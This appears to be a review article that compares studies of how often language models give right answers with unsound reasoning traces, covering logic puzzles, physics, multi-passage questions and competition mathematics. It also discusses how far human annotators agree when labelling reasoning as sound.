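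Unsound traces ended correctly only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The typical errors probably explain this. In six of the twelve puzzles, dropping one negation leads to the wrong answer "True". In the others, giving up early and answering "False" is usually wrong. The overall accuracy near 50% combines a small group of traces that were almost always right with a large group that did worse than chance, so it should not be read as guessing.

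These joint counts are reconstructed from rounded figures, but anyone can check them against the full set of labeled responses that Mondorf and Plank have published. A possible error in the answer key is more serious. Mondorf and Plank count six of the twelve conclusions as following from their premises, but listing the possible boxes shows that only five do: puzzles 1, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The sixth may be puzzle 12, where the annotators marked LLaMA-2-70B's "True" as correct. A box with only blue and brown marbles satisfies that puzzle's premises and has no purple marble, so the right answer is "False". A wrong key for one puzzle would affect at most 25 responses, and however those were relabeled, more than half of the right answers would still have unsound reasoning.

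LLaMA-2-7B also accounts for 28 of the 91 unsound right answers. Without it, the unsound share falls from 62% to 53%. The 300 responses cover only twelve puzzles, so they are not independent tests, and the exact percentage may not hold for other problems.

### Valid steps and wrong turns

The marble puzzles need little planning, because a solver who starts from the right marble can usually follow the premises to the end. Saparov and He studied problems in which a valid step can lead away from the answer. They tested OpenAI models from 2022 and earlier. Each prompt contained eight solved category problems and then a new one, which needed one, three or five inference steps. Each experiment used 400 problems. Only the strongest model, a version of InstructGPT called text-davinci-002, did better than chance.

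Most of the model's individual steps were valid. On five-step problems about invented categories, about 93% of steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. Yet accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance when the problems listed their rules in the reverse of the order used in the proof.

Saparov and He located the first step in each incorrect proof that was invalid, combined several inferences or departed from the reference proof. Most often it was a misleading step, which was valid but led away from the goal. The model sometimes returned to the reference proof, but the longer it stayed away from it, the less likely it was to return. Smaller models more often went wrong first with an invalid step or one that skipped inferences. The problem persisted when Saparov and He used self-consistency, a method that samples several traces and takes the most common answer, and when their examples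 showed a search backing out of dead ends. They concluded that the best model could make deductions but had trouble planning a proof.

A trace can contain only valid steps and never reach the answer. A high rate of valid steps shows that a model rarely makes invalid inferences, but not that it can choose the valid steps that lead to the answer. This choice matters more in harder problems because, as Saparov and He point out, a mathematical proof allows many more valid steps at each point than their puzzles do.

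When the categories and rules matched the real world, text-davinci-002 also did much better, and its performance did not drop between three and five steps. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which let the model skip intermediate steps. A correct answer about real animals is therefore weaker evidence of deduction than one about invented creatures such as wumpuses.

Saparov and He nevertheless judged final-answer accuracy an appropriate measure of reasoning, which seems to contradict Mondorf and Plank, but the two studies compared different things. Saparov and He compared averages and found that in experiments where the models gave more right answers, they also wrote more correct proofs. Two averages can match even when the right answers and the correct proofs belong partly to different problems. Their path-based criterion is also more lenient. Their prompts demonstrated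 complete proofs, while Mondorf and Plank's marble prompts had no demonstrations, and their problems included distractor sentences meant to block shortcuts. Final-answer accuracy may work reasonably well for comparing conditions in a tightly controlled test but still be a poor guide to whether a model reasoned well to reach a particular right answer.

### Knights and knaves

TruthQuest, a later benchmark from Mondorf and Plank's *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024), uses knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, so the premises may be false. In one example, Greeny states that Pinky is a knave, Bluey claims to be a knight, and Pinky states that Greeny is a knight and Bluey a knave. If Pinky were a knight, Greeny would be one too, but then Greeny's statement would be true and Pinky would be a knave, a contradiction. Pinky must therefore be a knave, which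 makes Greeny's statement true and Greeny a knight. Since Pinky's statement is false but its first half is true, its second half must be false, so Bluey is a knight.

Each character contributes a condition Pᵢ ⇔ Qᵢ, where Pᵢ means that character i is a knight and Qᵢ is what the character states. A solution must satisfy all the conditions. TruthQuest contains 2,400 puzzles with three to six characters, and each puzzle has exactly one solution. A response counts as correct only if it identifies every character. A random guess is right one time in eight with three characters and one time in 64 with six, so a right answer is much stronger evidence against luck than in a true-or-false task.

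Mondorf and Plank tested six open models: three versions of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. Without worked examples, most scored close to chance. Llama-3-70B, the best model, improved when the prompt included examples with full reasoning, but its advantage shrank as the puzzles got larger. The table gives its accuracy on puzzles in which characters make statements about themselves.

| | 3 characters | 4 | 5 | 6 |
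|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 13% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, no examples | 29% | 22% | 13% | 10% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, eight examples with reasoning | 60% | 26% | 21% | 20% |

Replacing "knight" and "knave" with made-up words such as "jabba" and "tette" made no substantial difference, so the models were probably not relying on memorized wording.

Two annotators then checked 360 responses from the Llama 3 models for six types of error. The smaller model, LLaMA-3-8B, made many kinds of mistake, such as sometimes misunderstanding what lying implies or contradicting its own earlier conclusions. LLaMA-3-70B's main difficulty, when given four worked examples, was working out what follows from a false statement. If Pinky's statement "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave" is a lie, three possibilities remain: both are knights, both are knaves, or Greeny is a knave and Bluey a knight.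 A model that reverses both halves of the statement gets only the last of these, which in the puzzle above would wrongly make Greeny a knave.

TruthQuest added a harder kind of inference and a more detailed account of how reasoning fails. But its error analysis gives the relative frequency of each mistake, not the share of correct answers that had unsound reasoning, so it has no figure comparable to the 62% from the marble puzzles.

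Researchers still use knights-and-knaves puzzles in 2026, but the scores above come from models released by early 2024 and don't show how current models perform. A higher score would not by itself establish sound reasoning. For example, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a version with only two characters and counts a puzzle as solved when both identities are right, so a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time.

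An example in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) shows how easily a bad argument can pass such a test. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A model that assumed accusers always lie would get both identities right without considering Oliver's statement.

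In these puzzles, a program can check intermediate claims as well as the answer. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) treats each identity as a true-or-false variable and each statement as a constraint, so that a program called a symbolic solver can test them directly. With this encoding, a solver can check "Zoey is a knave" by adding the opposite claim to the constraints and looking for a solution. It finds none, so the claim follows, regardless of the reason the model gave for it.

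## How often do newer models give right answers with unsound reasoning?

In two 2026 studies, people checked the traces and found errors in about 9% and 16% of those that reached right answers, compared with 62% for the 2023 models on the marble puzzles. The study that found 16% also sorted the errors by how much they mattered, and only about 1% of its right answers rested on a faulty argument. Figures in other studies range from under 1% to 69%, largely because the studies count different things as errors.

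### Physics questions checked step by step

Yeadon and colleagues label each trace by its first false step. They took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and kept physics questions that need no image, have one exact answer and take several steps of reasoning. After removing ill-posed questions, they had 79 left. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution per question, for a total of 237 traces.

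The researchers first had to correct the answer key. Of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense, and 14 of the final 79 questions have a corrected answer. Grading against the original key would have marked some right answers as wrong and, where a model reproduced the key's mistake, some wrong answers as right.

Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, and the lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 154 traces have a right answer. Of these, 130 contain no reasoning error and 24 (16%) contain one or more. The other 83 traces have a wrong answer, and all of them contain a reasoning error.

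That figure is less certain than the count of right answers. The lead author decided 16 of the 24 labels by adjudication. The human and model labelers could also see the right answer, which Yeadon and colleagues note may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reached it.

Most of the 24 errors did no damage to the argument:

- Eight occurred in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them. In a problem about quantum channels, for example, a model wrongly gave a rank as one, then calculated it correctly several steps later and used the correct value.
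- Seven concerned side claims. One model misdescribed the phase of a wave leaving a slab of material, but the question asked only for its amplitude.
- Seven were slips in numbers or algebra that left the result unchanged. One model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation, and because the factor squares to 1, it disappeared from the product.

The other two were substantive. One question was which group of parameters in a model of a violin changes when a player mutes the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the group, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The solution inferred "down" from a decrease in an amplitude. That answer was right only because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too. The other question, from higher-dimensional physics, was how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The solution counted zero and one pair, on the grounds that every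 non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice. The two values in the supposed pair are different, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the count of three was correct.

Two cases out of 154 is 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%.

In longer traces, too, many errors do not affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps serve as premises for later ones in the output of QwQ and R1, two early reasoning models. More than 80% of the erroneous steps never fed into a final answer. Of those that did, over 30% still led to a correct answer.

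### Right answers by shortcut

A model can also reach the right answer without a good argument and without writing anything false. For example, it can guess an answer, check that the guess fits the problem and submit it. Such a trace passes the first-false-step rule because it has no false step. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens, and they call it solution hacking. They count a solution as a hack if its answer is right but a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test.

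Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of LLM judges flagged those that took shortcuts. The share of right answers flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. It was about 21% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

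Physics had fewer such cases. In a run with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, shortcuts produced 5.2% of the right answers in physics. The typical shortcut is to assert a formula instead of deriving it, and the formula is usually wrong.

These are not soundness rates, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root (about 200,162), tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates together until the product matched. That trace is sound and proves its answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorization. Ren and colleagues call it a hack because the model searched where they expected number theory. By contrast, a trace in which the model guesses an answer and checks it against only some of the problem's conditions lacks closure, even if every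 statement in it is true.

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because, on 300 solutions labeled by experts, the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. But the panel missed 39% of the hacks and flagged 17% of the clean solutions, and at those error rates it would overcount hacks wherever they make up less than about 30% of solutions. False alarms may be rarer outside the labeled sample, which deliberately included many suspicious solutions. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems.

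Newer versions of the same model mostly take fewer shortcuts. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, the share of all solutions, right or wrong, that were flagged for shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0%. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, it fell from 20.7% to 13.4%. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8. Each family was judged by a model from outside it, so the trends within families are more informative than the differences between them.

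Ren and colleagues also told models to avoid shortcuts and to say so when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of this prompt, the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. Reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from problems that the models could not solve rigorously.

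### Questions with supporting passages

Chu and colleagues had people label 2,598 responses for local soundness, alignment and closure. Three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B, each answered 866 multi-passage questions, with irrelevant passages mixed in. Screeners had already discarded another 434 questions, mostly because the passages did not settle the answer or the question was ambiguous. The traces are short, about five steps each, because the two Qwen models ran with their thinking mode off and Ministral has no such mode.

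The models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly, and 79.3% of the traces were locally sound, but these were not all the same responses. Chu and colleagues do not report how many right answers had an unsound trace, but the number can be calculated from their other counts. All three criteria held for 1,914 responses, which guarantees a right answer. Another 13 responses were right and locally sound but failed on alignment or closure. The remaining 187 of the 2,114 right answers, or 8.8%, had at least one unsupported step.

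| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Locally sound trace** | 1,927 | 132 | 2,059 |
| **Locally unsound trace** | 187 | 352 | 539 |
| **Total** | 2,114 | 484 | 2,598 |

The average covers question sets that differ greatly in difficulty. Chu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the responses under the same guidelines. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three sets, it marked 49.4% of Ministral's answers as correct but only 30.2% of Ministral's traces as locally sound, so at least 39% of the model's right answers had an unsupported step. For Qwen3-32B on the same questions, the minimum was 11%.

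"Unsound" also means something different here than in the marble puzzles. Of the 936 unsound steps in all the responses, only 21% were invalid inferences. Another 68% stated a fact the passages do not support or misjudged what the passages cover, for instance by claiming they were insufficient. The rest were errors in comparing, ordering or calculating.

### Commonsense questions and other languages

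In *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) asked experts to annotate small models' reasoning on commonsense questions. In 14 to 24% of instances, the models gave the right answer despite flawed reasoning. If those are percentages of all answers, the percentage of right answers that had flawed reasoning would be higher.

*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared how six open models from the Llama and Qwen families answered multiple-choice questions in six languages. The questions were largely about history, geography and politics. Ovalle and colleagues translated the responses into English, cut off the final answer and asked an LLM judge which option the remaining text supported. This measures something close to closure. A Korean response about the share of the world's population living in poorer countries failed the test because it suggested "40% or 55%", both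 of which were options, and asked for more data.

When the answer was right, the trace failed to support the chosen option in 0.6 to 2.0% of English responses, depending on the model, and in 6.3 to 8.9% of Korean ones. Ovalle and colleagues emphasize that languages that do not use the Latin alphabet had at least twice as many mismatches, but among right answers Korean accounts for almost all of that gap. The rates for Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian were 0.7 to 2.7%, similar to those for Spanish. Translation may explain part of the Korean result, since Ovalle and colleagues report checking translation quality on only 30 responses, all in Spanish. Their judge also matched human annotators on just 15 of 24 test cases, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

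### Sound traces with wrong answers

The table for Chu and colleagues' study also shows that 132 of the 484 wrong answers (27%) followed a trace in which the evidence supported every step. Checking only the individual steps would not have caught these errors.

In total, 145 responses, including the 13 that happened to be right, were locally sound but failed on alignment or closure. In 51 of them, the model worked on the wrong question, and in 25 it stopped before establishing an answer. In the other 69, it established the right answer in its trace but submitted a different one, as Qwen3-8B did with the two film directors.

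Training on good examples can make this worse. When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on well-supported responses, accuracy and local soundness both rose on average, but the share of responses that were locally sound but inadequate increased from 5.4% to more than 10%. A training method that separately rewarded the links from question to trace and from trace to answer kept that share at 6.2%.

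Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in all 83 traces with wrong answers, so no sound trace had a wrong answer. Their format makes that combination unlikely, because the final answer is part of the last numbered step and would itself count as an error if it contradicted the preceding work.

### Competition mathematics

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied much longer traces in *Reasoning Jury*. They ran the open model Nemotron-3-Super 64 times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, a contest whose answers are whole numbers. A jury of four other language models then listed the defects in each of the 1,920 traces and rated their severity. Nemotron gave the correct answer in 80% of its attempts.

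| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 1,536 | 384 |
| Defects per trace | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Fatal defects per trace | 0.17 | 2.31 |
| Traces with at least one defect above "neutral" | 505 (33%) | 372 (97%) |

A third of the right answers came from traces with a flagged defect. At most 17% came from traces with a fatal defect, and the share is lower if some traces had several fatal defects. The overall figure is high partly because the traces were long. They averaged about 154 steps, and the jury flagged only 3% of all steps.

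Wang and colleagues warn that nobody has validated these defects. The contrast between right and wrong answers suggests that the jury was finding some real defects, but it doesn't show how many of the 505 flagged traces contained one. Some of the flags were for missing cases or unproved assumptions, which are serious faults in a proof, but AIME requires only a numerical answer.

Graders of proof problems mark the argument, so a right final answer is not enough. In 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* applied this standard to models' work on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and IneqMath applied it to a set of inequality problems. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of this work, models with strong final-answer scores still wrote proofs with broken logic or unjustified assumptions, and the best models' accuracy on IneqMath dropped substantially when every step was checked. These results cover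 models from 2025 or earlier and do not show how current ones perform.

Wang and colleagues give an example of what proof grading catches. An olympiad problem asks for all sequences of positive integers that satisfy a certain polynomial relation. To show that the gaps between consecutive terms eventually become constant, the solution claims that, apart from 1, every root of

rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

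has absolute value below 1. For k = 2 the left side factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false. The conclusion about the gaps is nevertheless true, because the sequences that solve the problem are arithmetic progressions. Checking the final answer would not reveal the error, but the proof fails without that claim.

The example comes from Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The solutions average 9.3 steps, of which human annotators marked an average of 3.9 as wrong. This is a much higher density of errors than in the AIME traces, but the benchmark was built to test error detectors, so its error rate is not an estimate of how often models go wrong in ordinary use.

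### Why the rates are not comparable

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports the highest rates. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 50 to 69% of right answers had reasoning that scored below 0.8 on a quality measure. On HotpotQA, a question set that Chu and colleagues also used, 84% of Qwen-2.5-7B's right answers had reasoning below that cut-off. Going by GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in Chu and colleagues' study, at most 12% of Qwen3-8B's right answers on HotpotQA had an unsupported step. Qwen3-8B is a newer model, but the gap is so wide that it probably comes more from how the two studies scored reasoning than from the models. A different cut-off would also have given a different rate.

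| Study | Questions | What counts against a right answer | Judge | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics, exact answers | Any false step | Physicists, LLM debate and adjudication | 16% |
| Chu and colleagues | Facts from several passages | Any unsupported step | Human annotators | 9% |
| Molfese and colleagues | Commonsense | Flawed reasoning | Experts | 14–24% of instances |
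| Ren and colleagues | Hard science and mathematics | A shortcut in place of a derivation | LLM panel | 8–44% |
| Wang and colleagues | AIME 2026 | Any defect above "neutral" | LLM jury | 33% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Multiple choice, six languages | Trace does not support the answer | One LLM | 0.6–9% |

Like the trace about Pip the wren, a real trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Yeadon and colleagues count the violin solution as an error, but its reasoning supports "down" and its final answer is "down", so it would probably pass Ovalle and colleagues' test.

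Even when the definition and the judge stay the same, the share of right answers that have unsound traces depends on both how many traces are unsound and how often an unsound trace still ends in the right answer. Four of the studies give enough counts to separate these two factors. In the table, "sound" means that a trace passed the study's own test for errors.

| | Sound traces | Sound traces that end right | Unsound traces that end right | Right answers with unsound traces |
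|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble puzzles, 2023 models | 19% | 95% | 38% | 62% |
| Several passages | 79% | 94% | 35% | 9% |
| Physics | 55% | 100% | 22% | 16% |
| AIME 2026 | 54% | 99% | 58% | 33% |

The marble and passage studies have nearly the same figures in the two middle columns, but their last columns differ widely because 81% of the marble traces were unsound, compared with 21% of the passage traces. About the same share of traces passed in the physics and AIME studies, but unsound traces ended in the right answer far more often on AIME. That could mean the jury flagged many defects that were harmless or didn't exist, or that Nemotron often recovered from real ones.

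One benchmark can also show more right answers with unsound traces than another simply because its answers are easier to reach by accident. *ReasoningFlow* compares GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, with AIME and attributes the harmless errors on GPQA to its format. A model that writes down a molecule's structure incorrectly can still pick the right option from a short list, while a wrong intermediate value in an AIME problem is less likely to lead to the right whole number.

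## How far do human annotators agree on what is sound?

Trained annotators can agree perfectly about which traces are sound on short logic puzzles, but they agree less on longer or less formal material. In two large annotation efforts, chance-corrected agreement about single steps was 0.46 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. People also agree more readily that a trace contains an error than on where the error is.

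### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 traces. They both call 90 sound and 2 unsound, and they disagree on the other 8, with each calling 4 of those unsound. Their raw agreement is 92%, but someone who labeled every trace "sound" without reading any would agree with each of them 94% of the time.

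Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. In the example, each annotator calls 94 traces sound and 6 unsound, so pₑ = 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.887 and κ ≈ 0.29. The person who never reads the traces gets a kappa of 0. The same raw agreement on a more balanced set would have given a much higher kappa.

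| | Mostly sound traces | Balanced traces |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "sound" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "unsound" | 2 | 46 |
| They disagree (split evenly) | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 89% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| If one says "unsound", how often the other does too | 33% | 92% |

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

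Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, and Dₑ is the rate we would get by pooling all annotators' labels and pairing them at random. With N labels, s of them "sound" and u "unsound", Dₑ = 2su / (N(N − 1)). The first set of traces has 188 "sound" labels and 12 "unsound" ones, so Dₑ ≈ 0.113. Since Dₒ = 0.08, α ≈ 0.29. For the balanced set, α ≈ 0.84. The two measures give nearly the same values here, but alpha also works with more than two annotators and with items that some of them skipped. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as "substantial" agreement and values above about 0.8 as "almost perfect".

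A low kappa on lopsided data can reflect real disagreement about the rare label. In the first example, each annotator flagged six traces as unsound, but they had only two in common, so their "unsound" labels are unreliable. Most steps in most datasets are sound, so a study of how often models reason badly depends on the rare label, and high raw agreement is weak evidence that this label is reliable.

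The same effect appears in real data. Before collecting labels for traces, Chu and colleagues had two people check whether the passages supplied with each question settled its answer. They agreed on 93.8% of the HotpotQA questions and 86.0% of the MuSiQue questions, but the alphas were almost equal, at 0.735 and 0.720. Agreement on HotpotQA was easier to reach by chance because 83% of its questions passed in the end, compared with fewer than half of the MuSiQue questions.

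### Perfect agreement on the marble puzzles

Mondorf and Plank report a kappa of 0.98 for the marble puzzles, which covers seven labels: five reasoning strategies, the correctness of the answer and the soundness of the reasoning. For soundness alone, kappa was 1.0 for every model, so their two annotators never disagreed about it. A single disagreement would have lowered kappa for LLaMA-2-70B to about 0.96. The annotators disagreed only about strategies, such as whether LLaMA-2-7B had joined the premises into one long statement, where kappa was 0.79.

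One of the five perfect scores, LLaMA-2-7B's, is meaningless. The model produced no sound traces, so both annotators must have called all 60 of its responses unsound. pₒ and pₑ then both equal 1, and the formula gives 0/0. The other four models provide a proper test of agreement, since 58 of their 240 responses were sound.

The puzzles are short and require no outside knowledge. Mondorf and Plank also trained the two annotators with explanations and many examples, had them label practice responses to expose ambiguities, and started the annotation only when both felt confident. The annotators then went through every response twice.

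Even so, kappa and alpha measure whether annotators agree with each other, not whether their labels are correct. The annotators' kappa for the correctness of answers was also 1.0, but Mondorf and Plank count six of the twelve conclusions as following from their premises when only five do. If both annotators worked from the same faulty answer key, they would have agreed perfectly while mislabeling one puzzle.

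Agreement falls when annotators must also identify the type of error. For the knights-and-knaves puzzles, Mondorf and Plank asked two annotators which types of error each response contained. Kappa was 0.70 overall, and agreement on individual types ranged from none to perfect.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports high agreement on legal reasoning. Three annotators used 11 written guidelines to label reasoning chains from a version of Mistral-7B, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.819. However, they compared labels on only ten chains, and another ten could easily have produced a quite different figure.

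### Step-by-step labels at scale

Chu and colleagues' study of questions with supporting passages gives a much firmer estimate. Two of six annotators labeled each response. They agreed about soundness on 95.1% of 12,101 steps (alpha = 0.726), and about 90% of their labels were "sound". When one annotator called a step unsound, the other did so 75% of the time. Both annotators flagged 910 steps as unsound and only one flagged roughly 590 others, so they disagreed on about two in five of the flagged steps.

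Agreement on the other judgments shows which parts of the task were hard. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct and whether a step was substantive (alpha was 0.99 for both). They agreed less on closure, or whether the trace's claims establish the answer (0.797), and on alignment, or whether the trace addresses the right question (0.739). Step soundness had the lowest alpha of all the yes-or-no labels.

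Disagreement about 5% of steps affects a much larger share of whole traces. The responses in Chu and colleagues' study have fewer than five substantive steps on average, yet 23% of them contained a step whose soundness was disputed. Counting disputes over the other labels too, 823 of the 2,598 responses (31.7%) went to a seventh annotator for a decision. If disputes over soundness arose independently at the same 5% rate in longer traces, 92% of 50-step traces would contain at least one.

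Agreement was lower for REVEAL, a dataset for testing programs that check reasoning. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), 13 annotators labeled answers by three older models, with five annotators for each answer. Alpha was 0.46 for whether a step follows logically from earlier ones and 0.49 for whether a Wikipedia passage supports a factual claim. Because about 85% of the logical steps in the main part of REVEAL were correct, an alpha of 0.46 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 86%.

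The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap between the two datasets. Chu and colleagues removed questions without a clear answer before annotators labeled any traces. A quarter of REVEAL's questions ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, and have no clear right answer.

### Finding the error

Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators independently judged the same 18 physics solutions, after studying worked examples and a training video. On average, two annotators agreed on 93.0% of judgments about the final answer and 85.9% of judgments about whether the trace contained an error. They named the same first false step only 43.4% of the time, and were within one step of each other 64.3% of the time.

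These rates are not corrected for chance agreement. If errors were as common in the pilot as in the main study, where 107 of the 237 traces had one, 85.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.72. That is close to Chu and colleagues' alpha, although the raw agreement is nine points lower than theirs.

Annotators in Chu and colleagues' study also agreed more often that a trace contained an error than on which steps were wrong. The reported agreement rates imply that both annotators judged about 530 traces locally unsound but disagreed about at least one step in about 330 of them.

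Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighboring steps were often both defensible as the first error. For example, one step may set up a mistake that the next one states outright. A label for the whole trace is therefore more reliable than a label for the exact step, and the same uncertainty affects any test that scores a program on finding the exact step.

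| Study | Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondorf and Plank, marbles | Is the trace sound? | 100% | 1.0 |
| Chu and colleagues | Is the step sound? | 95.1% | 0.726 |
| Chu and colleagues | Are all substantive steps sound? | 89.9% | 0.735 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Does the step follow? | About 86% (estimated) | 0.46 |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9% | About 0.72 (estimated) |
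| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Which step is the first false one? | 43.4% | Not reported |

### Why annotators disagree

Exploratory passages caused the most disagreement in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot. A model may try a formula, see that it fails and move on. One reader counts this as an error and another as normal problem-solving. After the pilot, they decided to count only false claims made during such an attempt as errors. This rule makes labels more uniform, but another group could reasonably have chosen a different one. Eight of the 24 errors they found in reasoning that reached right answers were exploratory or repaired, and not counting these would lower their error rate from 16% to about 10%.

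Omitted steps are another common cause of disagreement. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) compared a human annotator's labels with those of an LLM judge and found most disagreements in borderline cases. In these cases, the trace had a partly correct setup but lacked a key derivation step, took an unsupported shortcut, or justified a correct answer incompletely. Two human annotators can disagree for the same reason, because each must decide how much a reader may fill in.

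Jacovi and colleagues examined the 52 logical steps in REVEAL on which no three of the five annotators agreed. They could assign several complications to one step:

- Calculations or units, in 42% of the steps.
- An unclear reference or standard of comparison, in 31%.
- An invalid inference in an earlier step, in 29%.
- A dispute about whether the step was relevant, in 23%.
- General world knowledge, in 15%.

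The third item is again the problem of inherited errors. REVEAL's rules do not define the correctness of a logical step that follows an incorrect one, so annotators who disagree about step 3 may also disagree about whether step 4 should have a label.

Expertise matters too, though the evidence is thin. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that annotators who knew the subject, such as sports or science, would have disagreed less. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reports an extreme case in which ten raters in a Korean cohort flagged unsupported claims with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several annotators) of 0.018, practically chance level. The best pair of raters reached 0.583, and both had completed the study's English version, which used scientific claims. The paper attributes their agreement to familiarity with the domain. However, the shared language may matter just as much, and the highest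 kappa among dozens of pairs is likely to be inflated.

### When everyday inference departs from formal logic

Annotators can also disagree because words such as "if", "or" and "may" work differently in conversation than in logic. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) built a test around this difference, with 20 short inferences for each of ten patterns, 200 in total. Each pattern has one label for formal validity and another for whether people would normally accept it.

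| | Accepted in everyday reasoning | Rejected in everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Formally valid** | It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | You are obliged to tell the truth. So you are obliged to tell the truth or lie. |
| **Formally invalid** | You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | It is raining. So it is raining and it is cold. |

The obligation example is valid in standard deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. If someone tells the truth in every permissible situation, then in every permissible situation that person tells the truth or lies. But most people hear the conclusion as permission to lie.

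The cake example has the opposite problem. Formally, "you may have cake or fruit" requires only that at least one of them is allowed, and that could be the fruit. In conversation, people take it to mean that they can choose either one.

Conditionals cause similar trouble, because classical logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. For example, "2 + 2 is not 5" implies "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside".

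Ozeki and colleagues gave the test to four open reasoning models and to three models without reasoning training, which they prompted to write out their steps. Where the formal and everyday standards agree, the reasoning models gave the expected answer every time. On inferences that are formally valid but sound wrong, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer in 3 to 23% of cases, compared with 25 to 67% for the other models. On inferences that sound right but are formally invalid, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer in 12 to 40% of cases, and the other models in 48 to 93%.

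Telling a model which standard to follow only partly changed its answers. On inferences where formal logic and everyday intuition conflict, Ozeki and colleagues subtracted the share of everyday answers from the share of formal ones, giving a score between −1 and 1. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 0.45 without being told which to follow and 0.99 when told to follow formal logic, but only −0.52 when told to follow everyday intuition.

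Annotators have to make the same choice between standards. In one case, the premise was that you ought to recycle a plastic bottle, and the proposed conclusion was that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. The version of Qwen3-30B without reasoning training correctly stated the rule that "P" implies "P or Q", then rejected the conclusion because the premise does not support incineration. That step is invalid in standard deontic logic, but many readers would approve of it. Annotation guidelines need to specify in advance how to label such cases. The marble puzzles avoid most of them by using wording such as "but not both" and "if and only if".

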